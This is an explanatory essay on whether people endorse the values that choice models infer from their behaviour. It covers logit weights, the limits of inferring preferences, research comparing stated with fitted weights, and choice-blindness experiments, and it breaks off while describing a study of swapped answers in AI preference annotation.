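# Do people endorse the values a model infers from their behavior?

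## Inferring values from choices and asking people to endorse them

Preference inference means estimating what people care about from what they choose. Economists have fitted statistical models to individual choices since the 1970s, mostly to forecast demand, such as how many commuters will take a new train line or pay a toll to avoid traffic. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. It is now one of the main approaches to value learning, which means designing AI systems that estimate what people value from evidence such as choices, ratings and conversation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one large model of route preferences, with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic against distance,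 hills, safety and scenery.

A system that infers a person's values from their choices can show them the estimate and ask whether it is right. How informative their answer is depends on how the system made the estimate and how the person interprets the question.

### Fitting weights to choices

Take someone looking for a flat, and suppose that a flat has only two features, a monthly rent and a commute. A preference weight is a number for how strongly one feature moves the person's choices. Write w for the list of weights and Δx for the list of differences between flat A and flat B. The standard model puts the chance of choosing A over B at

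1/(1 + exp(−w·Δx))

where w·Δx means: multiply each difference by its weight, then add up. A total of zero makes the choice a coin flip, and every extra point multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7. The economist Daniel McFadden worked out this model, the logit, in 1973. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces a line from it to the methods that now train language models on people's comparisons of two answers.

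Say the weights are 0.8 for every $100 saved and 0.4 for every ten minutes saved. Flat A is $100 cheaper and ten minutes farther away. The total is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the formula gives about 60%.

To learn the weights, a system has to work backward from the choices. Suppose a renter, Ruth, has chosen between 200 pairs of flats. In every pair, one flat was cheaper but ten minutes farther away. When it was $100 cheaper, she took it 60 times out of 100, and when it was $200 cheaper, she took it 77 times out of 100. The logarithm of the odds is 0.4 for the $100 gap (60 to 40) and 1.2 for the $200 gap (77 to 23). Only the rent gap changed, so each $100 adds 0.8, and the ten minutes must subtract 0.4 to leave 0.4 for the $100 gap. In real records, pairs differ in many ways and no weights fit exactly, so the software searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

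The size of Ruth's weights alone doesn't show much about how she trades rent against time. If both weights doubled, she would take the cheaper flat 69% of the time instead of 60%. Her choices would be more predictable, but she would still pay the same extra rent to save ten minutes. Analysts therefore report the ratio of the weights, dividing 0.4 by 0.8 and multiplying by $100 to get $50. The inferred profile, the summary of her weights that the system could show her, reads "ten minutes of commuting is worth $50 a month to you".

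Transport economists often compute such figures and call them the value of time. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, gives an example from a survey of 771 commuters before the Bay Area's rapid transit system opened. Their choices among car, bus and carpool implied that they valued time inside a vehicle at 49% of their after-tax wage, and time spent walking or waiting at 129%. Because the ratio divides by the weight on money, it could take almost any value if the data can't rule out a weight close to zero. With a rent weight of 0.1, Ruth's ten minutes would come out at $400. Carson (2019) showed that for this reason the standard error of such a ratio, correctly calculated, is undefined. Displaying a round "$50" therefore suggests more precision than the estimate has.

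### Three renters with the same record

Omar has made the same 200 choices as Ruth, but he also cares about the condition of a flat, which the site has no field for. Its cheaper flats are shabbier, with old wiring and peeling paint. Each $100 off the rent attracts Omar with a weight of 1.6, but the shabbiness that comes with it puts him off with a weight of 0.8. His choices reflect only the difference, so the system fits a weight of 0.8 on rent and prints the same $50 as for Ruth, although Omar would actually trade rent for time at a rate of $25.

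This problem is well known in housing research. When more expensive homes are better in ways the data don't record, the fitted weight on price can come out near zero or even with the wrong sign, as if people enjoyed paying more. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that fitted weights can also reflect beliefs and constraints. If landlords in the center reject a renter who has no guarantor, the renter's record will look like that of someone who doesn't mind commuting by bus.

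Then there is Jo, who looks at the rent and nothing else. Jo means to take the cheaper flat every time but skims the listings, and misreads them more often when the rents are close: 40 times out of 100 when the gap is $100, 23 times when it is $200. That is the same record a third time. The nearer flat was the dearer one in every pair, so each slip landed on a shorter commute, and the fitting procedure turns Jo's slips into a liking for short commutes. Jo gets the $50 profile for a trade-off Jo never made. (A good many people do choose by shortcuts like this one.)

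Other flats would separate the three. These are the chances that each takes a flat that is $100 cheaper:

| | 10 minutes farther, shabbier as usual | 10 minutes farther, same condition | 60 minutes farther, shabbier as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| Omar | 60% | 77% | 17% |
| Jo | 60% | 60% | 60% |

So a researcher who can choose which flats to show, and who thinks to ask about their condition, can fix much of the problem, but better listings would not fix all of it.

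### Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The 40 times that Ruth passed up a flat that was $100 cheaper can be read in two ways. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, treat each of those choices as the right one for her, made because she saw something the observer did not, perhaps a balcony. Much work on value learning treats them as errors by a person who is roughly rational and a bit noisy. The formula is identical under both readings, but a system designed to help Ruth would look for more flats like the ones she chose if her choices were right, and steer her away from such flats if they were errors.

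Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalized this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. They then split the person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The one-line proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person does.

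Ruth's choices are therefore compatible with her wanting nothing, with her wanting whatever she picks, and with her wanting high rents and long commutes but being reliably wrong about how to get them. To represent the last case in the logit formula, we flip the sign of both weights, then flip the sign of the total because she chooses perversely. The two flips cancel, so the formula still gives 60%.

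Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. Most of their paper goes into showing that Occam's razor can't single out the sensible Ruth, even though the perverse one sounds like a far more convoluted story. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Any pair of planner and reward generates the behavior, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. The empty readings (she wants nothing, she wants whatever she does) add only a line or two to that description, so they are close to the minimum length. The perverse reading adds a couple of minus signs to the sensible one. The sensible reading has to specify how strong each human bias is and where it applies, so they expect it to be longer than the empty ones.

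That expectation is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The formal part assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and they concede that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. But the reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the language is reasonable, simplicity cannot distinguish Ruth's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody would take the perverse Ruth seriously. People can infer each other's wants with some success because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can extract them from behavior. For a flat-hunting app, the practical problem is more ordinary than reversed values. Somebody has to decide whether the 40 more expensive flats were mistakes, and once that decision is built into the software,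 the output looks like a finding about Ruth.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about people who want ordinary things. The user in their model tries options repeatedly and learns from the outcomes, but through a fixed distortion. For example, a commuter's train might be on time half the time, while the commuter remembers 30% of the late trains as having been on time. This commuter behaves exactly like someone with a perfect memory whose train is on time 65% of the time, provided the two start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. An observer who sees only their actions can do no better than guess which of the two it is observing.

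One possible remedy is to assume more about how people err. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much the observer's conclusions depend on that assumption. If the observer assumes only that a person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time, it can learn the person's favorite option in each situation but, in general, nothing about how the rest compare. If it assumes logit-style noise instead, it can recover all the rewards to within a known error. But a perfect logit chooser has to know the value of every option exactly, which is a strange assumption to make about someone whose mistakes are the problem.

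Inferring values and beliefs from choices is also easier when part of the answer is already known. In a study of professional tennis servers that Rawat and Rust mention, the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could infer from the serves what the players believed about their chances.

Intervening is another possibility. Biechy and colleagues show that making an option fail repeatedly exposes confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news more the surer they already are. A biased user stays with the option after an unbiased one would have given it up. The same test can fail when the distortion is constant, and few renters would want an app to delay their trains.

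Evidence about how someone chose can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because she wants the money or because she wants Bob to win and like her. Her move is the same either way, but examining her reasoning would show whether she was estimating her odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. For Jo, a log showing that the commute map was never open would be similar evidence. Using such evidence still requires knowing what the inner steps mean, which is easy for a labeled program but hard for a brain.

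### Asking the person

Asking people takes less effort than all that. Omar knows about the peeling paint, and Jo knows that the commute never came into it. Ruth can say whether she wants to keep choosing as she has, which no listing experiment can determine. This is why a designer would add a confirmation step, in which a system shows a user an inferred profile and asks whether it is right.

There are long-standing reasons to be wary of people's replies. Small warns that when travelers report the times and costs of their options, they may distort the numbers to justify the option they took. Armstrong and Mindermann considered using people's assessments of their own rationality but decided they could not use them directly, because such assessments shift with details as small as the order of the questions. Biechy and colleagues keep the user's feedback from the observing model because access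 to it might lead the model to reinforce the bias it is meant to detect.

Even a sincere reply is ambiguous. Suppose Ruth sees "ten minutes of commuting is worth $50 a month to you. Is this right?" and taps yes. She has accepted the profile, meaning she has let it stand as her own for whatever reason, perhaps to get to the listings. Her answer doesn't show whether she also recognizes it, a descriptive judgment that the profile correctly describes how she has chosen, or endorses it, a normative judgment that these are the weights she wants decisions to follow.

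Ruth could easily recognize the figure without endorsing it. Thinking back over her clicks, she agrees that she was trading ten minutes for about $50. But she was frightened about money at the time and has since spent a winter on buses, so she rejects the figure and wants commuting to count for more when her next flat is chosen. Jo might endorse the figure without recognizing it. It doesn't describe how Jo chose, but $50 for ten minutes sounds fair to Jo, so the app may as well use it from now on.

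A single yes/no button is a poor way to ask both whether a figure describes someone's choices and whether she endorses it. If Ruth taps yes because the figure describes her choices, and the system treats that as endorsement, it will show her more flats at the end of the bus line. If she taps no because she doesn't endorse the figure, and the system takes that to mean it fits her choices poorly, it will change a model that described them correctly.

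In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) show that a person's choices can themselves contain a split like this. Their example is a hiring manager who picks the woman when two candidates have the same qualification, and the man whenever the qualifications differ. No fixed set of weights produces that pattern. They describe it as an explicit preference for women and an implicit one for men, and give three psychological accounts that fit it equally well. The manager may prefer men but obey a rule against passing over an equally qualified woman. The manager may prefer men and want to hide it. Or the manager may have an unconscious good feeling about male candidates, which loses its force when gender is the only difference because the feeling is then easy to notice. A manager with the unconscious feeling might well be appalled to hear "you favor men when qualifications differ"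 and disown the preference. A manager who wanted to hide the preference might recognize it at once and deny it. The hiring record is the same in each case, so it cannot show which preference the manager would endorse.

### Changing the weights, the choices or the description

Someone who objects to a profile can revise it instead of rejecting it. Ruth could change the weights by moving a slider from $50 to $100 per ten minutes. That would raise her commute weight to 0.8, and the model would then predict that she takes the cheap, distant flat half the time, where she used to take it 60% of the time. She could also change the choices, by deleting the distant flats from her shortlist and letting the system fit the weights again. Omar stands by all 200 of his choices but objects to the description, because he was mostly accepting a building in worse condition in exchange for cheap rent. He would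 instead add the building's condition to the model as an attribute.

These call for different responses. Omar's objection is evidence that the model lacks something. Ruth's deletions are evidence that those clicks were a poor guide to what she wants. The slider is the hardest to interpret, since she may have moved it to correct an error about her past or to give an instruction for the future, and there is no way to tell which unless she was asked.

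### The two rates that matter

To judge how much an endorsement tells us, we need experiments with profiles whose accuracy the experimenter knows. A faithful profile matches the person's actual behavior under the stated model of choice. The $50 figure is faithful for Ruth. It is also faithful for Omar and Jo, as long as the stated model contains only rent and commute and the flats are the ones on the site. A faithful profile can therefore still be wrong about a person's reasons. A false profile does not match the behavior, because somebody altered it, generated it at random, took it from another person or inferred it wrongly. Ruth would be given a false profile if she were told that her ten minutes are worth $150, or if she were shown a stranger's figure.

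Studies need to measure both how often people accept faithful profiles of their values and how often they accept false ones. If 90% of people accept their own profile but 90% also accept a stranger's, acceptance gives a system no reason to think it has the right profile. The wider the gap between the two rates, the more acceptance should raise the system's confidence in the profile, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

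The rate for false profiles depends on how false they are. Hardly anyone could tell $55 from $50, and most people would probably reject $500, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the error. The rate for faithful profiles depends on what the experimenter asked. If people were asked whether they want to be guided by the profile, then Ruth, who recognizes the $50 but refuses to live by it, counts as rejecting a profile that accurately describes her choices.

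## Comparing stated weights with the weights fitted to choices

Ruth can check the $50 figure only if she has some idea how she traded rent against time. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people know how they make such trade-offs, mostly without showing them a profile. A participant makes a long run of choices or judgments and then states how much each attribute counted. The researchers compare these stated weights with the weights they fit to the behavior. For decades they usually found that the two matched poorly, but recent experiments have found a much better match.

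### A hundred choices between homes or movies

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of the studies, 723 "deciders" each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for movies. The homes were imaginary, but the movies were real, and people had to watch the trailer for one they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence. The researchers told deciders to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later.

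Afterward the deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had considered at all, and named the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each described their own method:

- deciding on one attribute and ignoring the rest, as Jo did with rent
- giving every attribute they considered the same weight
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

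Some of these can be combined. Counting these combinations and full weighting, in which a person gives each attribute its own weight and adds everything up, there are six possible methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each decider's choices, using the same kind of curve that turned Ruth's weights into a 60% chance.

The researchers scored each method by averaging the probability of the choices over all the weights the method allows, which penalizes a method for flexibility it doesn't need. Picking the method with the best fit would have favored full weighting over the shortcuts. Full weighting can imitate a person who looks only at size by setting the other eight weights to zero, so it never fits worse than that shortcut. To get one set of fitted weights per person, the researchers averaged the weights across the six methods, counting the more probable methods more heavily. When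 they tried the procedure on simulated choosers, it found the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

Only about 40% of the deciders used full weighting. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, which could make people look more ignorant than they were. Jo, for example, would truthfully report that only rent mattered, but researchers comparing that report with the fitted commute weight would count it as an error.

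### What people got right and wrong

For each decider, the researchers computed the correlation between stated and fitted weights across the nine attributes. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, with both weights rising together, and 0 means no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, which generated new pairs of homes for each person, and 0.57 for movies.

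A high correlation can hide errors that would matter in a profile. Suppose someone's fitted weights for rent, commute and a balcony are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the person reports 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The correlation is 1, but ten minutes of commuting is equivalent to $50 of rent under the fitted weights and $78 under the reported ones. The person also reports a weight of 0.5 for the balcony, which had no influence on the choices. Morris and colleagues also measured the difference between stated and fitted weights, which helps reveal such errors. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for movies.

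Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it to score a 1. Excluding these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. For movies, where 15% used a single attribute, excluding them lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.52. People were also doing more than remembering which attributes they had ignored, since the correlations across each person's three most heavily weighted attributes averaged 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for movies.

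People knew less about how they had made their choices than about their weights. In the two home studies, 35% and 36% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, as did 47% in the movie study. Guessing would give about 17%. Someone may therefore be right about what mattered but wrong about how it entered the decision, so agreeing with a list of weights doesn't amount to endorsing the model behind it.

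People's accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and none of the individual differences that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it. Their measures included questionnaires about how much insight people believe they have, so a system could not identify its reliable users by asking them whether they know themselves well.

### Did people know more than an onlooker could infer?

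A decider might score well without inner access, by recalling their choices or by assuming that most renters like space. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited 421 observers and paired each with one decider. The observers watched all 100 of the decider's choices and then answered the same questions about that person. They were paid more for more accurate answers, while the deciders had no such incentive.

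The observers still did worse. Their correlations averaged 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies, or roughly 0.63 and 0.32. This matters for the confirmation step because a system that infers weights also observes choices. If Ruth could only reread her own clicks, her answer would repeat evidence the system already had, but the gap suggests that people can add to that evidence.

Morris and colleagues think this is probably introspection, but they don't claim to have proved it. A decider may instead remember earlier flats or hold a private theory such as "I'm someone who'd hate a small home". But people with more experience of renting or of movies were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their decider did no better than other observers.

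The researchers also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Yet their average prediction about method across all the experts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

### The older case against self-knowledge

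Much of that pessimism goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied it had mattered. In another study, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

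Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a judgment apply a theory about what usually causes such judgments, rather than remembering how they made it. If the theory is right, an outsider who held it would explain the judgment just as accurately.

In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then reported how each fact had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' true effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Observers who saw only one-line descriptions of the facts, not the file, gave much the same answers as the readers on all four ratings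 and were just as accurate.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called this perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research, though no experimental program had continued it. (Their own experiments, in which people give reasons for choices that the experimenter has secretly swapped, are probably the nearest thing to one.)

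A separate line of research looked at experts. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two young stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies described by 11 indicators, such as dividend yield and profit trend. He estimated from the ratings how much weight each broker had given each indicator, and asked the brokers to divide 100 points among the indicators by importance. One broker's points came extremely close to the estimates, while the other's were further off.

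Even that result depends on how one measures importance. If changing one indicator moves a broker's average rating by two points and changing another moves it by one, their shares of importance are 67% and 33% when measured by the size of the movement, but 80% and 20% when measured by its square, as statisticians often prefer. Slovic tried both kinds of measure, and neither broker's points fitted the squared one well. He took this as a reason to prefer the first, since experts ought to have some insight into their own judgments. That is reasonable, but a study that chooses its measure this way can't also be good evidence that the insight exists. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman described their own experiment as an illustration of the method rather than a finished investigation, partly because of their sample.

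In a 1971 review that Nisbett and Wilson quote, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that studies comparing stated and fitted weights had all found "serious discrepancies" between the two. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies had found at least some match, which they attributed to training. Brokers are explicitly taught how much each indicator should count, so they could state decent weights before evaluating any company. To rule this out, they wanted researchers to ask brokers for their weights in advance, or for the average broker's weights, and to credit brokers with insight only if their own later reports were more accurate than those answers.

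### Why the results conflict

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report accurately when the real influences were easy to notice and plausible as causes. A table listing nine relevant attributes of a home meets both conditions, so the high correlations for homes are compatible with their theory. The position of a stocking on a counter meets neither condition. Nisbett and Wilson say openly that they picked their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

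The observers' results are harder to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's view that onlookers should generally do as well as the person who made the judgment. Morris and colleagues paid their observers and gave them far more information than a one-line description, but they still did worse than the people who made the judgments.

I think the main reason for the difference is averaging.

In the job-applicant experiment, each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could not measure how the spilled coffee had affected her individually. They could only compare the group's average report with the average effect. If clumsiness puts one reader off and charms another, and both know this about themselves, the opposite effects and the accurate reports of them cancel out in the averages. Morris and colleagues fitted weights to each person separately, so their method could detect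 this kind of self-knowledge.

Paying attention to their own thinking may also help people state their weights accurately. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had not shown people could never be accurate, and that a test of this would involve alerting people to watch their own thinking. The deciders had instructions to do roughly that, unlike someone scrolling through flats on a phone.

The way people state their weights also affects how well those weights match the fitted ones. Dividing 100 points among 11 indicators takes skill beyond knowing what one values. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes such studies as comparing two reconstructions of the same person, one from statistics and one from a questionnaire. When they disagree, either may be wrong, and the person may still have had insight.

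Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, avoided part of this problem by letting people recognize their weights instead of producing them. People could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to a confirmation step, or to having people judge a whole model of themselves. The other people's weights also serve as false profiles. But picking out one's own weights shows only that they look better than the alternatives. Someone who can do this might still accept a stranger's weights if they were shown alone.

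Some people find lineups hard to interpret. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a lineup in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'.

The doctors in that study were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted to their prescriptions. So a doctor's failure to recognize a fitted policy doesn't necessarily mean that the fit is poor.

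Finally, the researcher and the participant may mean different things by an attribute. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data from 1,396 people who rated 29,347 AI answers. Before rating them, participants said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them, such as being factual or creative. When the researchers measured each quality by a feature computed from the text, participants' priorities did not predict which answers they rated highly. When they used other people's impressions of the models instead, participants who prioritized a quality did favor models with a reputation for it. If the researchers had used only the first measure, participants would have seemed not to know what they wanted.

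### Getting by with fourteen choices

Few people will make 100 choices for an app. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, developed a shorter test called the Knowledge of Weights method. A participant makes 14 choices, each among three options with six attributes, and then divides 100% among the attributes by how much each influenced those choices. Because 14 choices provide little information about one person, the statistical model also uses data from the whole sample to estimate each person's weights.

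Cash and Oppenheimer found that stated and fitted weights correlated at about 0.5 across homes, jobs, colleges and dating partners, and at 0.39 for songs. These correlations are much lower than the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found, but they measure a different kind of agreement. Morris and colleagues tested whether a person who cares more about size than traffic reports it that way. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time, such as commuting, and tested whether the people who gave it more weight in their choices than others also reported giving it more weight. Knowing that nearly everyone cares about cost helps a person do well on the first test but not on the second.

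The correlation between stated and fitted weights would also fall well short of 1 even if people chose exactly by their stated weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated such participants, the correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65. In the homebuying study, 239 people took the test again a day or two later. Their fitted weights from the two sessions correlated at 0.47, compared with 0.76 for their stated weights. Guessing would predict 33% of the choices in the second session. Stated weights predicted 82%, nearly as many as the 84% predicted by weights fitted to the dozen or so clicks in the first session.

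A small experiment came close to the control Nisbett and Wilson wanted. In *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett had 67 people make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity, and 52 between two kinds of gift card. Stated and fitted preferences correlated at 0.83 to 0.90, and the match was close even for the 30 people who also stated their preferences before choosing. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that these people knew a rule and followed it, which isn't introspection. For a system that only needs the weights, knowing the rule would work just as well, although a single trade-off between two rewards is about the easiest such task.

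### When experience gives people the wrong summary

People brought their own preferences to all these experiments. Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019), in *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?*, instead manipulated the experiences from which participants could form a preference. Participants imagined dating 24 people who had varying amounts of an invented trait called Melb. Each date won or lost them ten points, and the experimenters controlled how closely the points tracked each person's level of Melb. Participants then said how much they valued Melb in a partner.

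When Melb was the only trait, people's answers followed the manipulation closely. They followed it less closely when there was a second invented trait. People also said they valued a trait more when the dating pool had more of it on average, even though the trait had no more effect on which dates went well. In the same way, a renter who has mostly viewed flats with balconies might overstate how much balconies mattered.

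Participants were given points in place of feelings of their own, so the experiment shows more about how people summarize a record than about how they know their own tastes. But results with real people are similar. Eastwick and colleagues report that the preferences people state for traits in a partner correlate at about 0.20 with the traits that drive their ratings of photographs and descriptions, and below 0.05 after face-to-face meetings. Stated preferences about flats may also match people's choices less well when they see the flats in person than when they compare them in a table.

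### How people chose and how they want to choose

Nearly all of this research tests whether people recognize the weights fitted to their choices, not whether they endorse them. Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to report how important the attributes had been in their earlier choices, not how important they seemed now. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, which applies their method to parents choosing schools, defines the relevant knowledge as awareness of the influence that factors have "and ought to have". A parent who gives test scores a weight of 30% could therefore be reporting how much the scores influenced their choice or how much they think the scores should.

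The older studies have the same ambiguity. If Nisbett and Wilson were right about the stockbrokers, the brokers were stating the weights they had learned to use, which were accurate only to the extent that the brokers followed their training. If Ruth moved her slider from $50 to $100 in one of these studies, the change would count as an error about her past choices, even if she meant it as an instruction for future ones.

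Morris and colleagues asked their deciders whether they had used each shortcut and whether one *should* use it, but left the answers to the second question out of their analysis.

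## Accepting a choice one did not make

Most confirmation steps show people only one picture of themselves, and Reilly and Doherty's lineup could not show whether people would reject that picture if it were false. The simplest way to test this is to give someone a false account of a single choice. An experimenter lets someone choose A, then hands them B and asks why they chose it. People often don't notice the switch and explain what they like about B. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden named this effect choice blindness.

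### A card trick with faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In each round, the experimenter held up two photographs, the participant pointed at one, and the experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In six rounds, the participant had to pick it up and explain the choice.

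In three of those six rounds, each photograph had a card showing the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter slid the hidden card to the participant and covered the visible photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds after the photographs were put down, the participant was holding the face they had rejected and explaining why they had picked it.

The researchers counted a swap as noticed immediately if the participant gave any sign that something was wrong. After the last pair, they asked increasingly specific questions and finally revealed the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed it could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. Correct picks counted even if the person also picked unswapped photographs. By this lenient standard, participants noticed at most 26% of the 354 swaps, and only 13% immediately. Participants with unlimited time to look noticed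 more swaps than those with two or five seconds. How alike the two faces looked made no difference.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations given after a swap could only be about the wrong face, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blond woman. Others must have referred to the original choice, such as praise for a smile from someone now holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

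Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it to participants as a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a swap. A user's confidence that they would catch a false profile may therefore be weak evidence that they would.

### Jam, tea and pension funds

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used the method in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider inside, so the experimenter could switch the contents by turning a jar over. Shoppers then took a second sample of the product presented as their choice and said why they preferred it.

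Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps at once. In total, they detected about a third for both jam and tea, including cases in which a shopper said only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. They detected fewer than half even of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Similarity did matter here, as shoppers caught more swaps between the most different products than between the most similar ones. Detection also varies with the type of face. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones.

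A pension portfolio is more like an inferred profile, because it has several parts and an experimenter can falsify just one. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), 98 people in Ireland built imaginary portfolios of three to six funds from the brochures of invented companies. A few seconds later, they saw their portfolios on a screen and explained each fund. In the second round, the experimenters replaced one fund with a similar one, and 24.5% of participants noticed. Those who hadn't noticed went on to a fourth round, in which the replacement was much riskier or much safer than the original, and 33.8% of them noticed. If everyone who noticed the first swap would also have noticed the second, 50% of all participants would have noticed the second.

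People were about four percentage points more likely to notice for each extra minute they spent on a portfolio, and about six points less likely for each extra fund in it. So one wrong figure may be harder to spot in a longer profile.

The explanations are more informative than the detection rates. Of the 115 that followed an unnoticed swap, 20% fitted the new fund and contradicted the old one. For example, someone who had picked American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia. But 62% described the original fund. One participant was shown a biotech fund and said they had picked it because it was based on European government bonds, which was true of the fund they had actually picked. These people accepted a portfolio they had not chosen but correctly reported what they had wanted.

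### Coming to prefer the swapped face

A person can fail to notice that their choice was swapped and still prefer their original choice. To find out whether preferences also change, researchers have to let people choose again.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) did this with 40 people and another set of faces. Participants explained six choices, three of which had been swapped, and rated both faces in the pair after each explanation. They then chose between all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

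Participants chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but returned to their original choice only 57% of the time after a swap. On a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.5 points higher than the other without a swap, and 0.35 points lower after one. By the end, when participants saw the faces one at a time, the original favorite was ahead again, but by 0.2 points instead of 1.2.

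Participants returned to their original choice 44% of the time after swaps they had missed, compared with 82% after swaps they had noticed. That comparison is weaker evidence, because someone with only a slight preference may be more likely both to miss the swap and to choose differently next time. The drop from 93% to 57% doesn't have this problem, because it covers both missed and noticed swaps and the experimenters decided at random which choices to swap.

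Participants also looked longer at a face they had to explain, and people tend to like what they have seen more of. So in a second experiment, the researchers openly handed 20 people the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people still chose their original face 78% of the time, compared with about 62% in a group of 20 who had explained a swapped face. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that believing one has chosen a face affects preference beyond the effect of seeing it. The finding is not universal. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) as a counterexample.

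If preference weights can shift in the same way, a user's later choices would not be a reliable test of a profile the user has already seen. Suppose an app shows Ruth a profile that wrongly says saving ten minutes of commuting is worth $150 to her, and she accepts it and starts paying more for flats nearer the center. Her new choices would fit the profile, and the app would count them as evidence that it was accurate from the start.

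### Swapped answers in AI training

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to do this for 20 pairs each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the answer the participant had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected as better. The participant then had to write a justification.

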